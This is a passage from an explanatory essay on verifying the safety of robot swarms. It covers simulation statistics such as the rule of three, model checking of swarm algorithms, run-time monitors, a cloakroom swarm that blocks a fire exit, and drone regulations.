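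Abeywickrama and colleagues present these limits as examples of emergent behaviour that nobody could predict from the controllers alone. This is doubtful for the fire exit, because the robots wander at random without knowing where the exit is, and the red zone takes up about 11% of the floor. If each of five robots were equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, at least one would be in the zone about 46% of the time, or 91 of the 200 seconds. The real figure is lower, as one would expect, since the robots start on the far side of the arena. A single robot would also break this limit eventually.

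### What a clean record proves

Suppose the team improves the robots' rule and the next batch of simulations has no failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If we set this to 5% and solve for *p*, we get roughly 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce 300 such runs in a row less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049).

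That is limited reassurance for a public building. A thousand cloakroom runs without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3% per run. But each run lasts only 200 seconds, so a four-hour event contains 72 such periods. If each had a 0.3% chance of failure, something would go wrong at about 19% of events. Five trials with real robots, all without a failure, would show only that the failure rate is below about 45%.

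Rare accidents are even harder to test for. Another cloakroom requirement allows less than one collision above 0.5 metres a second in a day of fault-free operation. Even if 300 simulated days passed without such a collision, the swarm could still have one on three or four days a year.

The runs also have to be independent. A hundred robots in one run do not count as a hundred trials, because they influence one another.

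### Checking every state of a small model

Simulation samples what a swarm might do. In model checking, a program works through every state that a simplified model of the swarm can reach, and if a requirement can fail, it returns a sequence of steps that leads to the failure.

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues checked the α-algorithm, the rule that makes a robot turn back when it has too few radio links. They put the robots on a grid whose edges join up. Each robot faced one of four directions and was either driving normally or trying to rejoin the others. They required that no robot stay disconnected for ever.

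Two robots that moved in step always met the requirement, but three did not. In one failure, two linked robots drive north together while the third sets off south. It loses contact after one step and turns back, but all three move at the same speed, so it never catches up. The two in front are still in contact with each other, so they keep going. The program found this weakness, which the β-algorithm was designed to fix, without anyone describing the situation in advance.

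The number of states limits the size of swarm the method can check. On an *n* by *n* grid, one robot has *n*² × 4 × 2 possible states, and *r* robots have that number raised to the power *r*. On a 5 by 5 grid, two robots have 40,000 states, three have 8 million, and ten would have about 10²³. Some of the checks with three robots took several hours.

Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015), in *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours*, cut the number of states by describing every robot's position relative to one of the robots, so that a group moving north and the same group moving south count as one case. This reduced one check of three robots from almost 10 hours to 7 minutes and raised the largest grid they could check from 8 by 8 to 16 by 16. The method helps less as robots are added.

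Probabilistic model checking can handle larger swarms if the model doesn't distinguish between individual robots. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, studied 100 to 500 robots that look for food, grab it, take it home and rest. The program they used, PRISM, can analyse models with up to about 10¹⁰ states. A hundred robots, each in one of five modes, have about 10⁷⁰ possible combinations. Recording only how many robots are in each mode reduces this to about 4.6 million, although tracking time and energy adds more.

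The counts don't include the robots' positions, and Konur and colleagues also left out collision avoidance. A model like this is suited to checking the limit on the number of stationary robots, but it can't show whether robots are standing in front of an exit.

PRISM gave a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy would stay at or above its starting level after an initial period. The check covered every chance of finding food from 0 to 1, so the figure is probably closer to the share of those conditions in which a swarm maintains its energy than to the likelihood that a particular swarm will. To estimate that likelihood, an assessor would also need to know how often each condition occurs.

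When a model has too many states to explore, a program can check a sample of its runs instead, which is called statistical model checking. Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, used both exhaustive and statistical model checking on a swarm of flying vehicles that copies foraging ants. The rule of three again limits what sampling can show. If none of n independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

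### Stepping in while the swarm works

A run-time monitor measures the swarm while it operates and acts before a limit is broken. In a cloakroom with 100 robots, for example, where ten stationary robots would break the limit, a monitor might command nearby robots to spread out once six were stationary.

In the best-known design, a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one misbehaves. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) traces how this idea spread through robotics and entered drone practice through the ASTM F3269 standard. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) extends monitoring from single robots to a whole reconnaissance swarm.

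Someone or something has to do the measuring, which is awkward in a group with no centre. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* moves away from central monitoring, which some of the same researchers had earlier used for partly centralised swarms, because everything depended on one monitoring point. Robots could instead pool their own estimates, as the Utah robots did when they looked for abnormal members, but faulty robots would then contribute to the measurement.

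Choosing what to measure is also difficult. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) notes that fixed rules for normal motion may be hard to write when a swarm's behaviour is complex, learned or emergent. A monitor that checks a specific limit avoids this problem because it only needs a definition of unacceptable behaviour.

The hardest part is deciding what the robots should do when the monitor acts. For a single robot on wheels, stopping is usually safe. AERoS requires that testers can shut down the whole swarm in an emergency, but a cloakroom full of stopped robots would break the limit on stationary robots, and some might block the fire exit. The safety filters that froze a group of wheeled robots in the learned chases caused a similar problem. A better fallback would send every robot to the delivery area, but they would have to find their way there during the emergency.

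### Objections to the evidence

A thousand simulated runs all share the errors of the simulator. The simple cloakroom simulator assumed that robots always detect objects correctly, so no number of runs could show what happens when they don't. The model checking had the same problem, because the team built its model from simulated data. They also averaged the data over all the trials, which could hide a failure that happens in one run out of a thousand.

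Abeywickrama and colleagues reply by comparing several methods, so that each can expose the others' mistakes. They call this corroboration, and it is a good reason to believe that the cloakroom robots block the exit. It would be weaker support for a pass, because one reliable failure is enough to reject a rule, but a pass is convincing only if the simulators are accurate or there are many physical trials. In the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone for about a fifth as long as with the real robots, so a rule that seemed barely acceptable there could be far outside the limit in practice.

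The second objection is that engineers don't test for hazards nobody has imagined. AERoS starts from a list of hazards, and even an exhaustive model check needs somebody to write the requirement. The cloakroom requirements do include faults. For example, when half the wheels of half the robots have motor faults, the number of stationary robots must rise by less than 10%. But in a trial by Bjerknes and Winfield, a healthy robot kept circling a broken one. It was trapped but still moving, so a count of stationary robots would have missed it.

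Searches for new patterns, such as novelty search, can find more hazards but cannot be relied on to find them all. It is better to limit the harm that any pattern can do. The cloakroom robots must weigh under 3 kilograms, carry under 2 kilograms, and travel below 0.25 metres a second near guests. A fully loaded robot at that speed hits with about as much energy as an apple dropped from 16 centimetres, whatever the rest of the swarm is doing. These limits do not require predicting the group's behaviour. However, each robot must stay within its speed limit, and the robots in the 2024 trials could reach 2 metres a second. The limits also do not stop slow, light robots from crowding a doorway.

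Group size and surroundings may also change after testing. The requirements cover up to four objects per square metre, counting boxes and robots, but the 2024 trials had only about 0.6. The cloakroom is meant for up to 10,000 guests, and nobody has shown that results from five robots carry over to the number such an event would need.

The swarm could be certified only for the conditions that engineers have tested, with a monitor to stop new robots from joining when the floor gets too crowded. Mathematical analysis can sometimes cover swarms of every size. Antuña and colleagues describe another group's method for finding a "cut-off", a number of robots whose behaviour represents swarms of any size. Dixon and colleagues proved that certain failures on a small grid must occur on larger ones.

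Small modelling choices can change the result, however. When Dixon and colleagues let two robots move one at a time instead of simultaneously, the robots could lose contact permanently. They judged that version unrealistic because real robots check their links several times in each step. An assessor would have to agree with that judgement before accepting the proof.

### What regulators require

No regulator appears to have accepted a swarm based on an AERoS safety case. The closest rules from 2025 and 2026 concern drones and mostly cover one operator flying several at once.

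The European Union has no rules specifically for swarms, according to Drones' *Regulatory-Compliant Integration of Drone Swarms*. Operators have to justify each plan under a general risk assessment called SORA 2.5, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency added to its guidance in *Regular update of the AMC and GM*. JARUS, the international group of authorities that developed SORA, has published an annex on flying several drones at once. Eudroneport's *Management of Multiple Simultaneous UA Flight Operation* explains that the annex separates drones flying in close coordination, as in light shows, from drones flying independently. Neither category depends on whether anyone specified the group's behaviour.

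The United States has been preparing a rule, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposed version, the Federal Aviation Administration would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case (Flying, *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*). The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), but its text was not yet public.

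Under case-by-case approval, an operator has to persuade the authority and could use an argument like AERoS to do so. Neither case-by-case approval nor AERoS specifies how much evidence is enough.

### A hazard foreseen and not prevented

The cloakroom robots' designers programmed them to follow a random walk and avoid obstacles. They wanted the robots to deliver the platforms and stay away from the fire exit. They listed a blocked exit as a hazard before running any trials, but had given the robots no means to avoid blocking it.

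The rule failed in tests on real robots. The failure did no harm because the exit was only a taped-off area in a laboratory. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose marking the exit with a radio beacon, programming the robots to stay away from it, and then repeating the tests.
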